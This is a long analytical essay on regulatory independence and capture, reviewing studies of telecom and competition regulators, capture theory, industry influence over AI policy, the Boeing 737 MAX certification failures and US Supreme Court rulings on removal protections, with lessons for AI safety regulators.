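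Maggetti suspected that a regulator independent of politicians may depend on the companies instead, because it "cannot be a servant of two masters". A study of whether regulators' heads leave after elections could not detect this, because a regulator captured by its industry might keep the same head through five governments and score as highly independent.

### Prices and investment

The clearest evidence that protecting a regulator's independence changes its decisions comes from telephone regulation. When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition around 1998, new companies had to pay the old national company an *interconnect rate* for completing calls to its customers. A high rate earns the old company more money and can keep its rivals out. In many countries the state still owned some or all of the old company, so the government had a financial reason to want the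 regulator to set a high rate.

*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) compared these rates in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. For each country and year, the researchers recorded which of 12 protections against government influence the regulator had. Rates were higher where the state owned more of the old company, but this difference was smaller where the regulator had more protections. The study is persuasive because the government's motive is known in advance and the researchers can see its effect on a specific decision.

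Other studies of the same market are less clear. Edwards and Waverman discuss a 2003 paper by Bauer, who also found that state ownership went with higher rates but saw no sign that a more independent regulator reduced them. They give his result little weight because he had only 15 observations, one for each country in 2000. *Regulation and state ownership*, which covers European telecommunications between 2000 and 2004, found only weak evidence that companies with state ownership got more favourable rates. If the favouritism was weak in those years, there was little for the regulator's protections to prevent.

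Investment is closer to the original argument, which was that nobody will build a power plant if they fear politicians will later cut its prices. *Regulatory Independence, Investment and Political Interference* (Cambini and Rondi, 2011) followed 80 European companies in energy, telecommunications, water and transport from 1994 to 2004, which made up more than 85 per cent of Europe's stock-exchange-listed utilities. The companies invested more once their country had an independent regulator, and more still if that regulator scored higher on Gilardi's index, whether their owners were private or public.

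Companies invested more under conservative governments, which are generally friendlier to business, but an independent regulator reduced this difference and sometimes reversed it. The regulator may have shielded companies from changes of government. But Cambini and Rondi also found signs that governments at either political extreme interfered with the regulator and brought back the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

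More investment doesn't always benefit the public. If a captured regulator let companies charge too much, they would probably also invest more, since nearly every project would be profitable. Cambini and Rondi don't examine the regulator's independence from the companies, which they consider beyond their scope. Their findings fit the theory that independence reassures investors, but judging whether customers benefited would also require knowing what they paid for the extra investment.

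Edwards and Waverman reviewed many studies of telecommunications outside Europe, including one by Scott Wallsten on Africa and Latin America. They report that better regulation typically went with more investment or efficiency, sometimes only when the country also privatised its telephone company. Several of these studies, including Wallsten's, reduced independence to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the regulator was separate from the ministry. A regulator whose head serves at the minister's pleasure and one with the strongest legal protection would both count as "yes".

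### The quality of decisions

Prices and investment depend on much besides the regulator. Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, looked at the regulators' work instead. They studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels and block harmful mergers, using 315 yearly ratings from 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. The ratings, from one to five stars, come from the *Global Competition Review*, a specialist publication. Its staff survey people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and add their own interviews and data.

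An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for legal independence raised the chance to just over 40 per cent. Giving it much wider powers, such as the power to open investigations, impose fines or issue binding rules, had a similar effect. Hiring 100 more staff had a smaller effect, even though half of the observations came from authorities with fewer than 100 people working on competition.

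These are averages, and individual authorities vary widely. On Koop and Hanretty's scale, legal independence ranges from −3.52 for the Polish authority to 2.17 for the Mexican one.

| Authority | Legal independence | Legal accountability to politicians | Stars, start and end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2004–2014 | −1.44 | −0.99 | 4 and 5 |
| United States (Federal Trade Commission), 2004–2014 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 4.5 and 5 |
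| Mexico, 2013–2014 | 2.17 | 1.23 | 3 and 3 |
| Poland, 2007–2014 | −3.52 | 0.10 | 2.5 and 3 |

Germany's Federal Cartel Office has an excellent reputation but little legal independence, and the economics minister can overrule its merger decisions. A well-established rule of law may protect it the way a statute has to elsewhere. Mexico's new authority had the strongest protection in the sample but earned only three stars in its first two years.

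The ratings also have weaknesses. Only about one in seven of the invited experts replied. Many of them represent companies that the authority investigates, and Koop and Hanretty cannot be sure what they based their star ratings on. The *Review* also says that it rewards authorities for taking on politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state-owned companies. An authority that ministers can't intimidate will find such cases easier to bring, so part of the link between independence and quality is built into the definition of quality. This is not necessarily a fault, since a willingness to bring cases against the government's friends is much of what people want from an independent regulator.

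Authorities with more *accountability*, meaning more legal duties to explain their decisions to ministers and parliament afterwards, tended to have lower ratings. Koop and Hanretty had expected the opposite, because people think more carefully when they know that they will have to justify themselves. Moving an average authority into the top fifth for accountability cut its chance of four stars from 20 per cent to about 12. The effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, so the safest conclusion is that these duties didn't help.

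These duties were mostly routine, such as producing annual plans, budgets and activity reports. The paperwork takes time, and Koop and Hanretty suggest that it may also let politics in indirectly, because an authority that must answer to a minister every year may start to anticipate what the minister wants to hear. A duty to publish the reasons for a particular decision, or to defend it in court, might have quite different effects. Koop and Hanretty would keep political accountability even if it somewhat reduced quality, because unelected officials who make decisions for a whole country owe its citizens an explanation.

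Independence and accountability seem compatible. The OECD finds that utility regulators with more independence tend to have more measures to hold them to account. Koop and Hanretty found no clear relationship between the two among the competition authorities they studied.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Jon Stern and John Cubbin, who reviewed the research on utilities in 2003, warned that countries which adopt effective regulators are also likely to be friendlier to private investment, markets and the separation of powers, any of which could attract investors by itself. Causation can also run the other way, because a government planning a large building programme may create an independent regulator to reassure the companies it needs. Investment would then rise after the regulator was created, but it might have risen anyway.

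Economists try to solve this with *instrumental variables*. They look for something that makes an independent regulator more likely but has no other connection to the result, and then use only the variation in independence that this factor explains. Good instruments are scarce. Edwards and Waverman criticise one study of telephone coverage for using the number of telecommunications workers per person as an instrument, since those workers also build the network. Edwards and Waverman use instruments themselves, as do Cambini and Rondi, whose instruments are features of each country's political and financial institutions. Cambini and Rondi's approach assumes that these features affected investment only through the regulator and the other policies in the model, which is hard to prove.

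Reforms also tend to happen together. Many European countries opened their telephone and energy markets, sold state companies and set up regulators within a few years. If prices fell afterwards, any of the three could be the cause. Koop and Hanretty say it is difficult to imagine many of these markets existing without an independent regulator, which is one reason they studied competition authorities, which mostly police existing markets. They also treated an authority as a new case whenever the law governing it changed, so they could partly compare countries with their own past.

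Researchers have studied the same question about central banks for longer, and *The independence of regulatory authorities* traces the idea of formal independence to that research. Those researchers also have a better measure of success, because inflation is a single number that every country publishes and that independent central banks are supposed to control. Even so, Hanretty and Koop describe the studies linking independence to better policy, mostly about central banks, as inconclusive. Cause and effect are hard to separate there too, because a burst of inflation can lead to a central banker's dismissal, and a researcher who measures independence by counting departures may then conclude that a lack of independence caused the inflation.

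The evidence favours independence, but not by a wide margin. The studies of prices, investment and decision quality use different data and methods, yet most find that independence helps, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The size of the benefit is much less certain and probably depends a good deal on the country.

### How much of this applies to AI safety?

The investment studies are the least applicable to AI. A safety regulator for frontier AI would have to block some releases, and higher spending by AI companies would not be a measure of its success. The telephone study is more useful because it concerns a government with its own reasons to favour a company. A government that depends on a particular AI company for defence or economic growth is in a similar position, even if it owns no shares. Edwards and Waverman's results suggest that legal protections can reduce such favouritism,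 though they measured favouritism through prices.

None of these studies measures whether independent regulators prevent rare disasters, and measuring that would take an enormous amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious accident each year is 2 per cent in a country with a dependent regulator and 1 per cent in a country with an independent one. Independence would then halve the annual risk, but after ten years about 82 per cent of the countries with dependent regulators would have had no accident, compared with about 90 per cent of those with independent regulators. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 years of data on each kind of regulator, added up across countries. With 40 countries in each group, collecting it would take nearly 60 years.

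AI makes the comparison harder still, because people use the same few models all over the world. One country's regulator might approve a model that then causes an accident in a country whose own regulator did everything right. Anyone counting accidents by country would then blame the wrong regulator.

Judging the work itself, as the *Global Competition Review* does, would be more practical. Experts could rate whether an AI evaluator uses up-to-date methods, picks the risks that matter and publishes findings that embarrass ministers or companies. These experts would need to come from outside the companies as far as possible, and a field of a few dozen organisations has few such people. Researchers could also borrow Edwards and Waverman's approach. If evaluators in several countries tested the same models, researchers could check whether each evaluator was gentler with its own country's companies,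 and whether better-protected evaluators showed less of this bias. The evaluators would have to publish comparable results, but for now they mostly work under private agreements with the companies.

A three-year-old AI safety institute has had too few leaders and changes of government for a study of departing heads to show a pattern yet. But a government that wants to protect a new AI regulator can already learn from how ministers removed the heads of other regulators. If ministers mostly wait for heads' terms to end rather than dismiss them, a ban on dismissal should come with a single long, non-renewable term.

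Maggetti found that agencies belonging to European networks were more independent in practice. In Koop and Hanretty's data, authorities in EU countries tended to get better ratings, though the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. This may be because they coordinate their cases with one another and with the European Commission. AI evaluators that shared methods and results with foreign colleagues might benefit in the same way, since a minister who wanted to soften a test would have to explain the change to people who knew the original.

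Koop and Hanretty found that wider legal powers improved a competition authority's ratings about as much as legal independence did. This may matter most for bodies like AISI, which have no such powers. The comparison is loose, because competition law is a mature field with decades of court rulings. But if it holds even roughly, a government that makes its AI institute independent without giving it legal powers would give up much of the benefit.

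## How do companies gain influence over regulators?

A regulator can be protected from political pressure by ministers and still serve the companies it oversees. The earliest economic theory explains this by votes and money. Later accounts add hidden information and how regulators see themselves.

### Large gains for a few, small costs for many

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples is the American quota on imported oil, which kept foreign oil out and raised prices at home. He put the cost to consumers at $5 billion a year or more, and thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

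There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the quota cost each of them about $25 a year. If 50 companies (an invented number) had shared the gain equally, each would have received $50 million. A company with that much at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign donations. A consumer who spent a day studying oil quotas and writing to Congress would probably have lost more than $25 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing anything. So the quota could survive even though consumers lost twice as much as the companies gained.

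Stigler also explained that the oil industry preferred an import quota to cash because a subsidy would have attracted new refiners to claim a share of it. He therefore expected industries to ask the state above all to keep out competitors, and noted that the board licensing American airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938.

The theory soon ran into trouble. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade, and that new environmental and consumer rules appeared over industry's objections. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, had already softened the theory. His regulator wants the largest possible majority:

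majority = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here n is the number of voters who benefit from a policy, N is the number of all voters, f is the chance that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the chance that someone who pays for the policy opposes her. Raising the industry's price increases both f and h. But close to the price that maximises profit, a further increase adds almost nothing to profit and still angers customers, so the regulator keeps the price below that level.

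Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies earn 25 at the profit-maximising price and customers get 12.5 in value beyond what they pay. Cutting the price by a fifth lowers profit to 24 and raises the customers' benefit to 18. A regulator who needs votes will take 1 from the companies to give customers 5.5. By the same logic, a politician who wants both donations and votes would ask AI companies for the safety measures that reassure voters most and cost the companies least. Requiring companies to publish a safety policy fits that description much better than giving a regulator the power to block a release.

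### The regulator who keeps quiet

Stigler treated the government as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) separated the regulator from the legislature it reports to. In the model, the company knows its own costs but Congress does not, and an agency with time and expertise sometimes learns them. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and claim that its search failed.

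As an invented example, suppose Congress needs a job done that costs a company either 80 or 100. If Congress doesn't know which, it has to pay 100, and a company with low costs keeps 20. The company would therefore spend up to 20 to stop the agency from reporting proof of its low costs. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so 20 of spending might be worth only 10 to the agency's staff. Congress could offer them slightly more than 10 for the proof. It could also reimburse the company's actual costs more closely. The company would then gain less by hiding its low costs, but it would also have less reason to become efficient. These precautions cost the public money even if nobody colludes.

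According to Laffont and Tirole, the favours companies use to influence regulators include future jobs, personal friendships, donations to the politicians who control the agency, and a willingness not to criticise the agency in public. They consider cash bribes uncommon.

This model fits AI testing well. An institute that had found a dangerous ability could report that its tests were inconclusive, and a minister would have no reason to doubt it, since AI tests often are inconclusive. Hiding the finding would be riskier if a second tester had its own access to the AI system. Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, as a company with a dangerous AI system would.

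### Thinking like the industry

A regulator may also favour an industry without expecting anything in return. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised America's national banks, proposed exempting them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thinks banks won such decisions partly by convincing regulators that deregulation was good for the country, and asks why regulators found this so easy to believe.

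One explanation for companies' influence over regulators is that people trust those they regard as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than other trainees. In another, people made more generous offers to players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. In finance, the same people often worked as regulators and lobbyists at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

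Status probably matters at least as much in AI, where company researchers earn far more than civil servants and have built the systems under test. Group identity could either strengthen or weaken companies' influence. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. Many people who join an AI safety institute presumably worry about AI. But the company employees they deal with are often safety researchers with the same worries, so institute staff may naturally trust them a little too much.

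In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak admits that he can't prove this kind of influence decides policy. For example, he says nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry has repeatedly and deliberately turned away from the public interest and towards its own, so an unintended drift doesn't count. Anyone who claims capture should

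- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that Olney expected it. Stigler's statistics don't prove capture either. He found that states with short rail journeys, where lorries competed most with trains, set stricter weight limits for lorries. Carrigan and Coglianese repeat Carpenter's alternative explanation, that states with long rail journeys may have fewer people for heavy lorries to endanger.

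Even the airline licensing board, the best American candidate for regulatory capture, doesn't fully meet the definition, because the evidence that the airlines caused its policy is weak. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. It makes sense for a historian to require such strong evidence before condemning an agency, but a government designing a new one can reasonably guard against influence that hasn't been proved.

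Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. *Strong* capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely different arrangement. Under *weak* capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it would without capture. In *corrosive* capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. This is the more obvious danger for AI, where governments have written few binding rules and companies can save a great deal by keeping them weak.

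### The channels in AI

Wei and co-authors (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts described companies setting the agenda, lobbying, funding academics and controlling information. Such interviews are useful for identifying which channels to investigate, but they can't show how much any channel changes policy.

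*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, they should have cited the most. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. However, the study did not measure how officials used the comments, and companies that can call officials directly or offer them access to unreleased models have less need to cite evidence in public comments.

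**Models, computing power and data.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. AISI also depends on companies for models, as its 17 days without new ones showed. Academics who might otherwise check the companies' claims depend on them in a similar way for computing power. When the US government launched a pilot programme in 2024 to give researchers access to AI resources, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits. The companies also hold the records of how people use and misuse their models, and outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to release.

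Companies may gain influence over officials through the prospect of a future job. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, also joined Anthropic that year. People move in the other direction too. Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had once led a research team at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone went easy on a company while in office. In Laffont and Tirole's account, the damage happens when officials start to think about their next job while still in office, so banning them from lobbying after they leave would only partly address it.

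A regulatory official who used to work for an AI company and still owns its shares gains financially when the regulator approves its model. American law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances, but allows waivers for interests too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, received such a waiver while keeping some technology investments. People can also have a financial interest in stricter rules. Dan Hendrycks ran a nonprofit that co-sponsored a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, and had co-founded a company that sells AI safety tools. After opponents of the bill pointed this out, he said he would give up his stake.

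**Elections.** In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. AI companies and investors therefore fund both sides, though far more of the money seems to support light regulation. The effect of this spending is hard to measure from election results, because a legislator who has seen a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may drop a bill without receiving any money.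 A regulator whose budget depends on that legislator may become cautious too.

Companies can gain influence over rules by taking part in drafting them. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Around a thousand people and organisations took part, but the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies a better hearing than everyone else. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted. Judging whether the other companies got more than they should have would require comparing the drafts with an independent view of what the code needed, which is Carpenter and Moss's first test.

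### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a much better documented case of a regulator relying on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking for it, because it has never had enough engineers to do it all. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and they reported to the FAA. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

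The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the new aircraft seem familiar, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

After two MAX aircraft crashed, the House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated what Boeing had failed to tell the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react when the flight-control software, MCAS, activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this and did not report it. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff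 knew of the change, but the group that decided on pilot training did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2017 Boeing discovered that the warning for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. The FAA learned of this only after the first crash.

The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure. These employees were checking their own employer's product, and their managers had deadlines to meet.

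A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. The FAA soon estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed another 157 people.

Some of this was deception, and a misled regulator isn't necessarily captured. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The committee also reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions at Boeing's behest, which looks more like capture.

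Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects for delegated work and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, penalises managers who interfere with the delegated work and protects whistleblowers. The manufacturer still pays these employees. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees but had not eliminated those opportunities.

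An AI regulator with few testers of its own would probably end up relying on company staff, as the FAA did with Boeing. It would be less able to oversee them than the FAA, which had decades of experience and mature technical standards. The Boeing case suggests that such a regulator should at least choose these staff itself and require them to report unfavourable results directly to it.

### Do large companies want strict rules?

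Some critics of AI regulation worry that the biggest companies will welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The arithmetic is plausible, since in a hypothetical case a required $5 million safety assessment would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent at one earning $50 million. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and many critics saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors. OpenAI's position on mandatory rules has changed more than once since then.

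Some research on older industries supports the idea that large companies use regulation to hurt smaller rivals. Carpenter and Moss discuss a 1987 study in which Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and called this "predation". The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the rules on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. Carpenter and Moss object that rules can survive for other reasons, including public support and the difficulty of changing American law. The fact that a rule harms small companies more isn't evidence that large ones designed it to do so. Politics sometimes favours small companies, as in Stigler's oil example, where the smallest refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

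So far, there is limited evidence that large AI companies seek regulation to keep rivals out. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The law California passed a year later imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones to keep rivals out. It gives equal weight to the risk that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and media companies, might use an AI regulator to protect their own work from automation.

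Carpenter and Moss suggest why companies may find it easier to campaign for weak rules than for strict ones. Every company saves money when a safety rule is removed, but a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others, so they have more trouble agreeing on it. That could change if a few AI companies had already paid for expensive safeguards and wanted the law to impose the same cost on everyone else. Such a law might well serve the public too, but the companies' support for it would be little evidence either way.

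## What makes a regulator's independence last, and what ends it?

For most of the last century, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the standard model of a protected regulator. Congress created it in 1914 to police unfair business practices, and gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Officials at more than two dozen other agencies had similar protection, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026). In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats without accusing them of any of these faults, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could.

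### Boards and staggered terms

A minister who wants a favour from a regulator has to persuade or frighten one person if it has a single head, but three if it has a five-member board. The members who refuse can tell the public what happened. It is also harder for a member to hide evidence, as the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model could, when a colleague from another party has read the same file. But boards are slow and make it less clear whom to blame. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

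Staggered terms stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once. If five seats become free at equal intervals and everyone serves a full term, the number of seats a government fills in four years is roughly 20 (five seats times four years) divided by the term length in years.

| Length of term | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 5 |
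| 7 years | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| 10 years | 2 | 4 |
| Any length, if the government can dismiss members | 5 | 5 |

On a five-member board with evenly staggered five-year terms, a government can appoint a majority by its third year. With ten-year terms, it can fill only two seats in four years, one short of a majority. If one inherited member resigns early or is removed, it can fill a third. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, as the Supreme Court noted in a case about one of them, Lisa Cook. A president who waits for terms to end fills two of those seats in four years, though governors often leave early.

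When Trump took office in 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, gave up her seat a few weeks later, as is customary. Once the Senate confirmed her replacement, he could have had a three-to-two majority without dismissing anyone. Dismissing the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, therefore added little to his voting control, but it removed the two people who had access to the FTC's files and a reason to object in public.

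The limit on party membership didn't prevent this, because it caps one party's seats without reserving any for the other. A president can leave the remaining seats empty. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented from the 2026 ruling, pointed out that enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

### Dismissal only for cause

A rule against dismissal without cause forces a government to give a reason that a court can check, but the court may rule too late to help the official. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the FTC two years into his term over policy differences, and Humphrey died soon afterwards. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for his estate, which had sued for his unpaid salary. It reasoned that the FTC's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive branch, so Congress could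 protect the commissioners from the president.

Presidents then mostly left such officials alone. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Wilcox* that no president since at least the 1950s had tried to remove one without a legitimate reason. Officials who ran agencies alone lost their legal protection from removal about five years before board members did. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that in 2020 the Court struck down that protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), partly because one person ran the agency.

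A district judge reinstated Slaughter in July 2025, but the Supreme Court let her dismissal take effect that September while it considered the case. She was therefore out of office for nine months while precedent still formally protected her. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the FTC's protection against dismissal violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies. Roberts overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except its observation that the rule need not apply to an agency with no executive power.

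The ruling concerned only the FTC, and Roberts expressly left open whether its reasoning applies to the Federal Reserve and to specialist courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) takes this to mean that the FTC ruling clearly covers the board. Declining a case does not decide the legal question, but it left in place a lower court's ruling that Congress cannot protect the board's members from removal without cause.

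On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Court decided by five votes to four that Congress can protect the Federal Reserve's governors. Trump had tried to remove Governor Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that the president must tell a governor the charges and let her answer them before removing her. It also required a serious reason for removal but did not fully define one. It left lower courts to decide whether the allegations against Cook were true and serious enough, and let her stay in office meanwhile.

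The majority based the Federal Reserve's exception on history, treating it as the successor to two early national banks. The First Congress created one in the 1790s, with directors who did not answer to the president, and a later Congress created the other. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that the governors are only partly safe, because presidents can still threaten them and make demands. A rule that allows dismissal for misconduct also gives a government a reason to search the past of any official it wants to remove.

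AI regulation has no precedent from the 1790s, and if Congress created a regulator that could set safety rules for AI companies and sue those that broke them, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders. The president might not be able to dismiss the leaders of a body that only tested models and reported to Congress. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as part of that work. Congress already has an audit office whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. American legislators may therefore have to choose between an AI overseer with strong legal powers and one with secure leaders. Koop and Hanretty's findings on competition authorities suggest that either choice would have serious drawbacks.

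Besides his historical argument, Roberts made a democratic one, that voters know whom to blame for an agency's mistakes if the president controls it. He also doubted that protected agencies had ever escaped politics, because officials whom the president can't dismiss tend to pay more attention to Congress. Sotomayor answered that Congress had given these agencies their powers on the understanding that no president would control them fully. Removing that condition leaves a president with powers that Congress might never have granted him, and to take them back Congress would probably need enough votes to override his veto.

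Congress can still make a commission harder to control by requiring a minimum number of members, or a large majority, before it acts. If a board has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and needs four votes to act, the president's side needs at least one opposition member to agree. But if the president dismisses both opposition members and doesn't replace them, the board can't act. Wilcox's dismissal left the labour board with two of the three members it needed to decide cases, so it couldn't decide them for most of 2025.

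An AI regulator with an empty board would benefit companies if they could release models unless it objected. If every release needed its approval, none could go ahead, and companies would press the president to fill the seats.

### Who controls the money?

A legislature that votes on a regulator's budget every year can punish it without changing its legal status. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed restricting television advertising aimed at young children, which angered broadcasters and food companies. In 1980 Congress briefly let the FTC's funding lapse and passed a law that blocked the proposal, though every commissioner still had full protection against dismissal. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since the 1970s. The office closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

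A regulator can avoid the yearly vote by drawing its money from elsewhere. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Separate funding had protected the bureau from Congress's yearly budget, but not from an ordinary law or a head who declined the money.

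Levies on industry also avoid the yearly vote, but they bring the companies into the negotiations. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines since 1992. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate how quickly the agency should review applications. Companies can't withhold a fee the law requires, but together they can influence what the regulator promises in return. A permanent levy at a rate fixed by law would give them fewer chances to bargain, but it would leave the regulator short of money if its work grew faster than the levy.

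### Instructions from ministers

A government can control a regulator by telling it what to do, without dismissing its leaders. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, gave the White House several ways to direct agencies that Congress had made independent. The agencies must submit important draft rules to the White House for review. The budget office can set performance standards for agency heads and adjust how the agencies spend their money. Agency staff may not officially interpret the law in a way that contradicts the president or the attorney general. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

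A commissioner protected from dismissal might have resisted some of the instructions in that order. After the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can enforce them by firing commissioners who refuse.

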